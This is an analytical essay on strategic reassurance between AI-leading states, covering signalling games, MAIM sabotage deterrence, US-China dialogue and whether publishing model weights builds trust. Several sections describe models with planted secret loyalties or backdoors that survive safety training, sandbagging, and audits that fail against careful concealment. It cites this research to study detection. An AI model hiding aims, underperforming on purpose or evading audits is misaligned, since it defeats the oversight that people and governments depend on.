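Failing to carry out a threat lowered the president's approval by 22 points, whereas breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12. When the president cited new information as the reason for breaking the promise, the drop was only 2 points, which could be chance. A government that wanted to abandon a promise about AI could probably cite new intelligence about its rival, and these results suggest its voters would hardly mind.

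Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. Their respondents still punished broken threats but were no less supportive of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. Yoder adds that such experiments simulate acute crises, whereas a rising state has to reassure its rivals for years and under several leaders.

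Foreign audiences seem less forgiving of broken commitments. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 Americans about a hypothetical military buildup by either China or Japan. When respondents learned that the buildup could count as breaking an earlier commitment to peace, the share who would believe China's future commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the fall was 5 points and not statistically significant. Breaking promises therefore damages a rival's credibility, at least with the people it most needs to reassure.

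A record of restraint also makes assurances more credible. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, described a future crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to disputed islands. They varied which country was militarily superior in the region and whether China had honored an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made China's threats about 0.40 points more credible but its assurances 0.18 points less credible. Having honored the earlier deal made its assurances 0.34 points more credible.

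Reputation could therefore more than offset an ordinary advantage in power, at least in this survey. But no state has a record of how it behaves once it dominates everyone else, and a state in that position might not care whether foreigners believed its next promise.

### A state about to become dominant

Patell and Guest consider a state, A, that is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep it. In their paper A is the United States, but the model could apply to any leader in AI. A's rival, B, can still attack before A gains that advantage.

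A is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained state gains nothing by using its dominance against B, while an aggressive one gains V_D. A knows its own type, but B knows only the probability that A is restrained. The game then has three steps.

1. A chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero.
2. B observes the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. A war costs each side c and ends the game.
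3. If B has not attacked, A becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its position. If it does, B loses V_B, which is greater than c. If A holds back, both sides score zero, apart from anything A has spent on its signal.

B therefore prefers peace to fighting, and fighting to being dominated. The signal can take any of Quek's four forms, which differ in when A incurs m and whether A can avoid it. The table shows A's payoff for each form. V_D is zero for a restrained state.

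| Kind of signal | B attacks | A exploits its dominance | A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Installment cost | −c | V_D − m | −m |
| Tied hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Reducible cost | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

Suppose first that the signal is a sunk cost of m, that dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive A, and that war lowers each side's payoff by 10. In a separating outcome, an aggressive A sends no signal, which reveals its type and leads to war, so its payoff is −10. If it copies the signal instead, B leaves it alone and it later exploits its dominance, for a payoff of 50 − m. To deter it from copying, m must exceed 60.

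But a restrained A that sends a signal of more than 60 ends up below −60, when it could have sent nothing and fought a war for −10. It will therefore send a signal of at most 10. Separating the types takes a signal of more than 60, so no signal works. More generally, an aggressive state will give up as much as V_D + c to signal and a restrained one only c, because both want to avoid the war but the aggressive state also wants to survive until it can collect its prize. If both types send a signal of 10 or less, B learns nothing and acts on whatever it believed before.

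Installment costs fail for the same reason. A incurs them later, but they are the same whether it exploits its dominance or holds back, so they don't affect its choice.

Penalties for breaking a promise are more effective because they do affect the final choice. Suppose A will lose m if it exploits its dominance and nothing if it holds back. Once dominant, an aggressive A compares 50 − m with zero, and holds back if m is at least 50. Both types therefore behave when

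m ≥ V_D

B can then leave A alone. This is a pooling outcome, so B has not learned whether A is aggressive, but it knows that A will not act aggressively. A penalty of 40 would be too small, because an aggressive A could make the promise, wait, break it and still come out 10 ahead.

An aggressive A in this version of the game has no reason to reveal itself, however large the penalty. It gets a war and loses 10 if it refuses to make the promise, but gets at least zero if it makes the promise, since it can always hold back.

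Patell and Guest find that the types separate only if an aggressive A also dreads leaving its dominance unused. It might fear, for example, that B will later build powerful AI of its own and erase the lead. Let r be the cost of this fear to an aggressive A that holds back. It will refuse to make the promise if it prefers an immediate war both to breaking the promise later and to keeping it. This requires

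m ≥ V_D + c and r ≥ c

With the same numbers, the penalty must be at least 60 and the loss from the fear must be at least 10. B then learns A's type, but ends up at war with every aggressive A. If r is only 5, an aggressive A would rather make the promise than fight, and a penalty of 55 is enough to make it keep the promise.

Reducible costs work much like penalties. A hands over a deposit, which must again be worth at least 50, and recovers it by holding back. Patell and Guest think this more promising than relying on reputation, because it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments wanting to punish A. They suggest an escrow in which a third party holds A's assets, possibly including AI chips housed abroad. But if the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, A could wait and act the next day. A dominant A might also be able to take the deposit back by force.

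### How dominance weakens a promise

These results treat m and V_D as fixed, although AI could change both. This creates the power shift problem: a penalty that deters a state today may not deter it once AI has made it far stronger. Suppose A deposits assets worth 60, more than the 50 it would gain from dominance. If AI then makes A ten times richer, losing the deposit might matter to it only a tenth as much. The penalty would then be equivalent to 6, and an aggressive A would have a net gain of 44 from breaking its word.

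Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, that A could deposit things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts, or add to the deposit as its economy grows. It is harder to ensure that A's reputation stays valuable to it, because a dominant state may no longer need anyone's cooperation. They expect A would still lose something by breaking the promise, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals peacefully. But they doubt this would be enough on its own.

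A penalty that takes effect automatically would not depend on the strength of A's victims. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centers if A launches a first strike. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, if a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted by a deadline to keep them lifted. With AI, though, a false alarm could be disastrous, and A might build new systems that the switch did not control.

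The type shift problem is that a restrained state may become aggressive. New leaders take office, and the prospect of enormous power may change the ones already there. Suppose B is certain that A is restrained now, but thinks there is a probability p that it will be aggressive by the time it is dominant. If B waits, it can expect to lose p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. It therefore waits only if

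p ≤ c / V_B

If war costs B 10 and domination would cost it 100, B will tolerate at most a 10% chance that A turns aggressive.

This derivation assumes that A will exploit its dominance if it turns aggressive, but by the paper's earlier result, a penalty of at least V_D would deter even an aggressive A. The limit on p therefore matters mainly when the penalty has fallen or the value of dominance has risen. For example, if A accepted a penalty of 60 when dominance was worth 50 to its aggressive politicians, and a later leader valued dominance at 80, the penalty would no longer deter that leader.

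The most complete answer would be to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, A could build AI systems that always refuse to help destroy another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse that reliably. B would also have to confirm that A's known systems would refuse and that A had no others. Finally, A's AI might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help.

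The guarantee would also have to hold each time a new model replaces the old one. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which a system refuses to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. They warn that the rule could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. The strongest possible proof of restraint, one that bound every later model, would itself be a form of lock-in.

### How much doubt a rival can accept

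The limit on p applies to any source of doubt about what A will do. It is also a special case of the threshold ℓ / (g + ℓ) for cooperation. B gains g = c, the cost of the war it avoids, if it spares a restrained A, and loses ℓ = V_B − c if it spares an aggressive one. To spare A, B must therefore be at least 1 − c / V_B confident that A is restrained, or 90% with these numbers.

Small doubts can add up to more risk than B will accept. Suppose B is 95% sure that A is restrained today and sees a 6% chance that a restrained A will change. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06, or about 10.7%, so B attacks.

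B's decision depends at least as much on the stakes as on the evidence. If B thinks domination would last forever and puts the loss at 1,000, it will tolerate only a 1% risk. If it would lose 80 in a war, as it might in a nuclear exchange, and 100 under domination, it could tolerate an 80% risk. The model also assumes that a preventive war always succeeds. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping A, and a failed attack didn't change A's later behavior, the tolerable risk in the original example would double to 20%. In the last two cases, B holds back because attacking is unattractive, and may trust A no more than before.

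Patell and Guest answer the pessimistic reading of their own model by arguing that real rivals will be much less certain than B. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state will get one, or that the leading state would use it to destroy others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the choice between racing toward superintelligence and pausing, also notes that researchers have challenged the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage. A dominant state would need to survive retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, with tolerable losses. A rival might also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case the reassurance has to last only until the rival catches up.

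These doubts can make the problem solvable. Suppose B puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 60%, the chance that A would then get one at 50%, and the chance that A would use it aggressively at 50%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 15%. To lower that risk to 10%, A has to reduce B's estimate of the chance of aggressive use from 50% to one third, which is far easier than reducing that estimate to 10%.

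However, sunk costs do not make A's signals credible even when dominance is uncertain. An aggressive A with only a 30% chance of reaching dominance has an expected prize of 15, so it will accept a sunk cost of up to 25 to avoid a war, while a restrained A will still accept no more than 10.

Penalties can partly reassure B, because aggressive governments do not all value dominance equally. Suppose half of them value it at 20 and half at 50. A penalty of 30 would restrain the first half, reducing the risk in this example from 15% to 7.5%. B would then hold back, even though the penalty would not stop the other half.

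Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several modest measures. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. It could also give Congress a larger role before any first strike and tell more legislators about secret weapons programs. Regular diplomacy would provide fresh evidence that the government's aims had not changed.

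A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled strike might take an hour and involve no soldiers, so it could fall outside such a definition. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

The reply is persuasive while dominance remains speculative. But if A's lead kept growing, B would become surer that A could dominate it. If B put each of the first two probabilities at 90%, it would hold back only if it thought the chance that A was aggressive was about 12% or less. A would then have to reassure B almost completely, just as its penalties were becoming less effective.

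### When the lock-in may already have happened

In Patell and Guest's model, B fears an act that A has not yet decided whether to take. A lock-in, however, may already have happened in secret, and applying the model to that case requires reasoning beyond the paper's results.

A penalty influences a future choice because someone will weigh it before acting. If A's security forces already run on AI systems that enforce a fixed rule, there may be no later decision to influence. The systems would follow the rule whether the penalty was 50 or 5,000. The government might regret what its predecessors had built and be unable to change it. Giving the legislature more say over war would not help if the systems would act the same way however it voted.

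The type shift problem is also reversed. An honest actor has left its future open, so its successors may become aggressive. A faker's values are fixed, and it has less need to hurry than an ordinary leader, who will age and lose office. A rival that looked only for policy changes could find the faker more consistent than the honest actor.

The penalty is also hard to trigger. B would notice if A tried to destroy it but might never notice a hidden lock-in, so A's expected penalty for faking is only the full penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose the lock-in is worth 50 to A if B leaves it alone, A would keep this gain even if caught, and the chance of exposure is 10%. If A can still dismantle the lock-in, the penalty must be at least 500 for A to do so. If A cannot dismantle it, the penalty must reach 600 before A would refuse the agreement and face a war in which it loses 10.

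Penalties that large would deter honest actors too. With a 2% chance of a false accusation, a penalty of 600 means an expected loss of 12, which is more than an honest actor would lose in the war. Raising the chance of exposure works better. With a 60% chance of exposure, a penalty of 100 would be enough to make the faker refuse, and an honest actor's expected loss at the same rate of false accusations would be only 2.

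Forced reversibility can deal with a past act without exposing it. A could agree to replace the models that run its security forces with new ones trained from scratch under joint supervision. A loyalty hidden in the old models would disappear with them, even if nobody had found it. An honest actor would pay for the retraining and perhaps give up some secrets, while a faker would also lose its lock-in.

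Suppose the replacement costs each type 8. An honest actor accepts, because a war would cost it 10. A faker also accepts, because giving up the lock-in and bearing the cost of 8 leaves it at −8, compared with −10 from a war. B again learns nothing about type, but it may not need to, provided that the replacement really removes the lock-in. If B began with a 30% suspicion and thought that one lock-in in five would survive, its remaining doubt would be 6%, within the 10% it can accept. However, B would struggle to establish the one-in-five figure, because a copy kept on undeclared computers would survive every time.

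## The case for deterrence or limited contact instead of trust

If a rising power's signals are hard to believe, its rival may prefer a policy that works whether or not they are sincere. It could threaten to wreck any AI project that might make the other side dominant. Or it could stop trying to judge the rising power's intentions and talk only about dangers that both governments want to avoid.

### Sabotage in place of trust

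The best-known proposal for deterrence is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They start from the fear that a state with sole access to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overwhelm its rivals and perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons. They think no promise could remove that fear, and give the example that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use the system only peacefully.

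Under MAIM, each government watches the other's AI projects and prepares to disable them. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a very large number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. A government that sees its rival approaching this point starts with covert interference in training runs, moves on to open cyberattacks, and bombs data centers as a last resort. A rival that expects this response has less to gain from racing ahead, so it holds back or negotiates. This applies to honest and aggressive governments alike, because either would face the same attack if it began a recursion.

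Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation instead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple version of the logic. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the upfront cost of striking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least about 22, while one with a 10% chance requires a prize of at least 1,000. States keep the chance of success, π, low by hiding missiles in submarines. According to the paper, nothing similar restrains a race to AGI, because a leader whose AGI obeyed it would dominate the follower too thoroughly for the follower to strike back. Sabotage therefore has to succeed before the rival builds AGI.

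The more a government values dominance, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose dominance is worth 50 to a government and the project costs 10. The project is worth starting if its chance of surviving sabotage is above 10/50, so sabotage must work at least 80% of the time to deter it. If dominance is worth 1,000, sabotage must work at least 99% of the time. Sabotage can be less reliable if the government also faces further punishment. In the first case, if a foiled project also led to hostilities that cost the government 40, sabotage that worked 45% of the time would be enough.

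*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restore the last undamaged version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Threats against other targets could compensate for these limits, but MIRI considers them much more likely to cause escalation.

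Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it stopped nobody. Threats aimed at recursion would push a rival toward less risky methods, and a rival that fortified its data centers would have less to spend on research. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but a delay protects the slower side only if that side uses the time to catch up or reach an agreement.

### What each side has to see

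*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, but that this would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the major powers have both. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to read their secrets.

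It is easier to see a data center than to know what the AI inside it can do. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow considerably after the main training run. A foreign government would have to judge both the country's progress and its models' abilities through spies.

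Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of attack to secure inspections that would help detect violations. MIRI calls this circular, since a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through those inspections. MIRI would instead draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but everyone would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

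Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can rely on espionage at first and add formal verification later. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while the start of a recursion might look like ordinary research.

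The threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that China would risk nuclear war by attacking American data centers, and might prefer to risk American dominance. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would search the other's projects for signs of danger and could easily misread them.

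Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on superintelligence itself. They argue that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that MAIM would at least add agreed steps of escalation and regular talks. They are probably right about the source, but a government that announces it may attack also gives its rival a reason to hide and disperse computers, which is what Mazarr recommends. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence, warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

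If a rival fortified its projects and refused transparency, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation that it was belligerent. But an honest government that feared an attack might do the same, so this evidence would be weaker than they suggest.

### Why sabotage is a poor answer to lock-in

MAIM is designed for a project that is huge and unfinished, but a lock-in could be small. The models in which Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty had at most 32 billion parameters, and a rule about who commands the security forces might not need a new training run. Satellites would not detect the heat from such a small project, and a government would lose little if it were sabotaged. If a lock-in is worth 50 times what it costs to build, a saboteur would have to stop 98% of attempts to deter a government from trying, which is hopeless for a saboteur who doesn't know where the project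 is.

A lock-in can no longer be prevented once it is complete. Bombing one data center would not destroy copies of the AI stored elsewhere, and threats might not work either. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Brundage warns that AI systems may not be deterred from escalation in the way humans are.

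Deterrence is more useful against what a state does after lock-in. If its neighbors can stop it from becoming dominant, they can survive its permanent hostility. But they would have to keep up the threat for as long as the lock-in lasted, and resist attacking on mere suspicion.

### Talking without bargaining

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange between technical experts. Each side would describe how it tests models and limits their risks, and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. The agenda would cover cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and failures such as defective code that could damage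 critical infrastructure.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep bargaining out of the talks for now, mainly because Washington and Beijing do not yet trust each other enough. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, after the two governments have gradually built confidence. Bargaining could also bring in disputes that would sink the talks. Chinese developers publish almost all their models openly, so Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its industry. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave that subject out, along with export controls and Chinese access to the most advanced American models. They recall that at a 2024 meeting in Geneva, Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade disputes.

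The model for limited contact is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favored the policy for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. A dishonest government could make such a statement or exchange testing methods as easily as an honest one, so doing either reveals almost nothing about whether a government is honest. Exchanging methods could still help an honest government find a loyalty that an insider had planted in its own models, but the other government would have no reason to believe the result.

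Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, judges enforceable formal agreements between the United States and China "politically untenable for both countries at present". The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Governments also lack the experts and computers to check companies' claims themselves. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

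The argument about American incentives is incomplete, because a treaty might restrain Chinese developers, which American law cannot do. But Chatham House's forecast doesn't depend on that argument alone. Chatham House expects that durable governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is plainly worse than cooperating. That could be far too late for lock-in, because well-hidden lock-in might cause no crisis until someone tried to reverse it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control agreements outright.

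### Whether a rival needs much trust

All these positions would matter less if an AI lead could not make a state dominant. James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared enemy, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads in one operation, with thousands of uncertain steps that it could not realistically rehearse. The enemy could also add decoys or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities. Despite its tiny economy, North Korea is quite secure against invasion by far richer states because it has nuclear weapons.

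If Fearon is right, a nuclear power can tolerate far more doubt. In Patell and Guest's model, if its arsenal cut the loss from domination from 100 to 20 and the loss from war stayed at 10, the risk it would accept would rise from 10% to 50%. States without nuclear weapons could not tolerate this extra doubt. Nuclear powers would not benefit either if their leaders believed Fearon was wrong, and Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses in the same volume that leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical facts.

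*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reaches a similar conclusion about China. It recommends restraint, a strategy of fewer military commitments and more trade and investment. On this view, an American lag in AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten the US homeland, and nuclear deterrence makes that unlikely. The paper therefore recommends less reliance on punitive trade measures. By this narrow standard, however, a permanent autocracy inside China, or one imposed on China's neighbors, would not by itself count as a threat.

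Other RAND researchers would focus on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes strengthening the American AI industry against attack and preparing to counter new AI weapons, however the technology develops. Mazarr would add formal promises by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, which would leave time to adapt.

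The 2025 volume still allows for reassurance. Mueller thinks it is slow, because foreigners look for actions that confirm their suspicions and believe actions over words. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would mark military AI with digital watermarks or run it on distinct hardware, so that rivals could tell it from civilian AI. This is much more ambitious than the Brookings exchange, but a watermark would identify a military system without revealing whom it obeyed.

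### Where the three views part

Optimists and skeptics disagree about whether any measure would burden a faker much more than an honest actor. Optimists expect the risk of exposure to do so, while skeptics reply that a state on its way to dominance may soon be able to ignore the penalty for being caught. Supporters of MAIM, who would do without trust, set the question aside because they would stop a dangerous project whoever ran it.

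They also disagree about how much outsiders can see. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the size of data centers to make projects visible, while Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread training across many sites or conceal it. Poor visibility would damage resilience least, but it would damage deterrence as badly as trust, because a government that cannot find a project can neither confirm that it is harmless nor sabotage it.

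If rivals agreed to share control, they would have less need to see everything. One way to share control is Patell and Guest's escrow, in which chips are held abroad. MAIM is a hostile substitute, in which each government keeps the power to break the other's machines without permission. Chatham House's account of Chinese secrecy suggests that Beijing would resist any arrangement that exposed its models. Mueller argues that accepting vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could inflict enough harm to matter.

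Finally, trust may take longer to build than the technology allows. Kydd's solution requires an early round with substantial stakes, and MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until confidence has grown. Forecasts in the 2025 volume differ widely. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Vaynman and Volpe thought it could arrive in five to ten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, the dialogue agreed in May 2026 has about nineteen months to move from comparing test methods to agreeing on limits.

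## Whether publishing model weights shows that a developer has nothing to hide

A developer can publish a model's weights without negotiating anything with a rival. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds, and anyone who downloads them can run it. Chinese companies already publish models close to the frontier. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) calls it the largest open-weight model to date and reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

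Both of those American models are closed, but a wary government has good reasons not to trust Moonshot more than either American company just because it publishes its weights. Most of those reasons would apply to a developer in any country.

### What a rival can do with the weights

A government that runs the model on its own computers can question it as often as it likes, and the developer never sees the questions. This makes rare triggers easier to find. In the earlier example of a condition that one test in ten thousand meets, tripling the number of tests to 30,000 would reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. The developer might notice that many odd questions if they came through its public service.

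Weights also give the examiner control over the model's entire input. A chat service normally accepts only the user's side of a conversation. Someone with the weights can write the first words of the model's reply, or have the model continue a plain document, which sometimes reveals things it has learned to conceal when answering as an assistant. The examiner can also read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text.

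Finally, the rival can retrain the model to try to remove any loyalty before using it, but this is unreliable. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that planted backdoors could survive safety training, and that training a model against its bad behavior could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can also escape full inspection.

### How often auditors find a planted aim

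In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and tested whether people could find it without knowing what it was. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues report in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that three of the four teams found it. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, could recover it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors who could see only a model's inputs and outputs could not identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

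These results suggested that investigators would succeed if they had access to a model's internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with less encouraging results. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 versions of an open Llama model and trained the models not to admit it. Many of the behaviors are minor, such as flattering the user, but one is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

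| What the investigating agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus control of the raw text, with prompts the agent wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus control of the raw text, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

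The best results came from controlling the text and trying many prompts. A developer could allow both remotely without publishing the weights. Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

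How a model had acquired its behavior affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Access to the weights therefore helped least against the most careful concealment, which is the kind a rival would expect from a developer with something to hide.

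These percentages could be too low or too high. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to use the same tools more effectively. But they also note that behaviors planted by a short, narrow round of training may be easier to find than aims that arise more diffusely. The averages also include behaviors that anyone might notice in conversation. Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow secret loyalty in a model, and an automated auditing program that was not told whom the model served did no better against it than their questioning techniques.

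False alarms are another problem. An agent that must submit ten guesses will submit ten even when the model is honest. Adjusting models to be more honest often made them admit to faults they did not have. Under the earlier cost test, an honest developer could tolerate a false-accusation risk of less than 3%, and a method that produces false confessions could easily exceed that.

### What the published file leaves out

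Even a perfect audit would clear only the published weights, and the developer may be running a different model. A rival can check a public service by sending the same prompts to the service and to the downloaded model, then comparing the answers statistically. The rival cannot run this test on a model that plans operations inside a defense ministry. A private model could also differ from the public one only by a short period of extra training.

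The weights contain no readable record of how the developer produced them, but an earlier version of the same model would help outsiders investigate this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues compared models' internal activity before and after a round of training, and that an AI investigator could infer the subject of that training much better from the comparison than by questioning the model. A developer that publishes only the finished model prevents this comparison. Releasing earlier versions as well would be a fairly easy improvement, although the developer would still choose which versions to show.

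Institutional lock-in may leave no trace in a model's weights. A government could enforce an unamendable command rule with a published model that has no secret loyalties, because the model would only need to follow its instructions. If foreign auditors confirmed that the model was obedient and had no hidden aims, they would be confirming properties that make it suitable for enforcing the rule.

### Who bears the cost of publishing

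An honest developer loses a lot by publishing its model weights because it cannot take them back. Competitors get a capable model for free, and criminals can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer with something to hide can limit its own loss by publishing a clean model and withholding the incriminating one.

Take the figures from the cost test, in which a rival's trust is worth 5 to an honest actor and 50 to a faker, and exposure costs the faker 100. Suppose that publishing a model costs either type 4, and that concealment costs the faker only 1 more, since it would have built the private model anyway. Publication deters the faker only if the chance of exposure, d, satisfies

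4 + 1 + 100d > 50

so d must be above 0.45. Now suppose that one faker in ten is careless enough to publish the disloyal model itself, and that auditors catch half of those. Then d is 0.05, and the faker can expect to pay 10 for something worth 50. If auditors caught every disloyal model that anyone published, d would still be only 0.10. Better audits would do little for the signal as long as the faker decides what to publish.

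A state that publishes its best model might also reassure its rivals by giving up part of its lead. They would have less reason to fear its dominance, whether or not it is honest. This works only if the published model is the state's best and rivals have enough chips to use it. Publication would also give the model to everyone else, including people the state has good reason to fear.

### Why Chinese developers publish

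Publishing weights may be good business for a company trying to win customers abroad, so it may not be the sacrifice that the calculation so far has assumed. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that downloadable weights have helped drive the adoption of Chinese models outside China. Xinhua reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the gains abroad to low prices and improving capabilities, so openness is only part of the explanation.

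Beijing also has a political motive. According to TechRepublic, the Chinese government has spent years promoting open AI development to expand its influence abroad. Xinhua presents open models as a way to help poorer countries and as an alternative to a Western oligopoly.

Honest developers and fakers share these ordinary motives. If a company loses 4 units of value in secrets by publishing but gains 6 in new business, both types will publish even if doing so earns them no extra trust from rivals. Suppose 60% of honest developers publish and 55% of fakers do. A rival that was 80% confident in a developer's honesty would be about 81% confident after seeing it publish.

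Export controls that the Chinese government proposed on October 16, 2026 for 23 AI technologies would give developers another reason to publish weights. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) lists the thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release. A company that wanted to open-source a listed technology would get an automatic license when it reported the release.

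Rong Zhihui (2026) applied these rules to particular models in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the limit on parameters. The open versions of Kimi and Qwen would escape the restrictions, but ERNIE would not because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the global top ten, and it too would escape because its developer has published the full weights.

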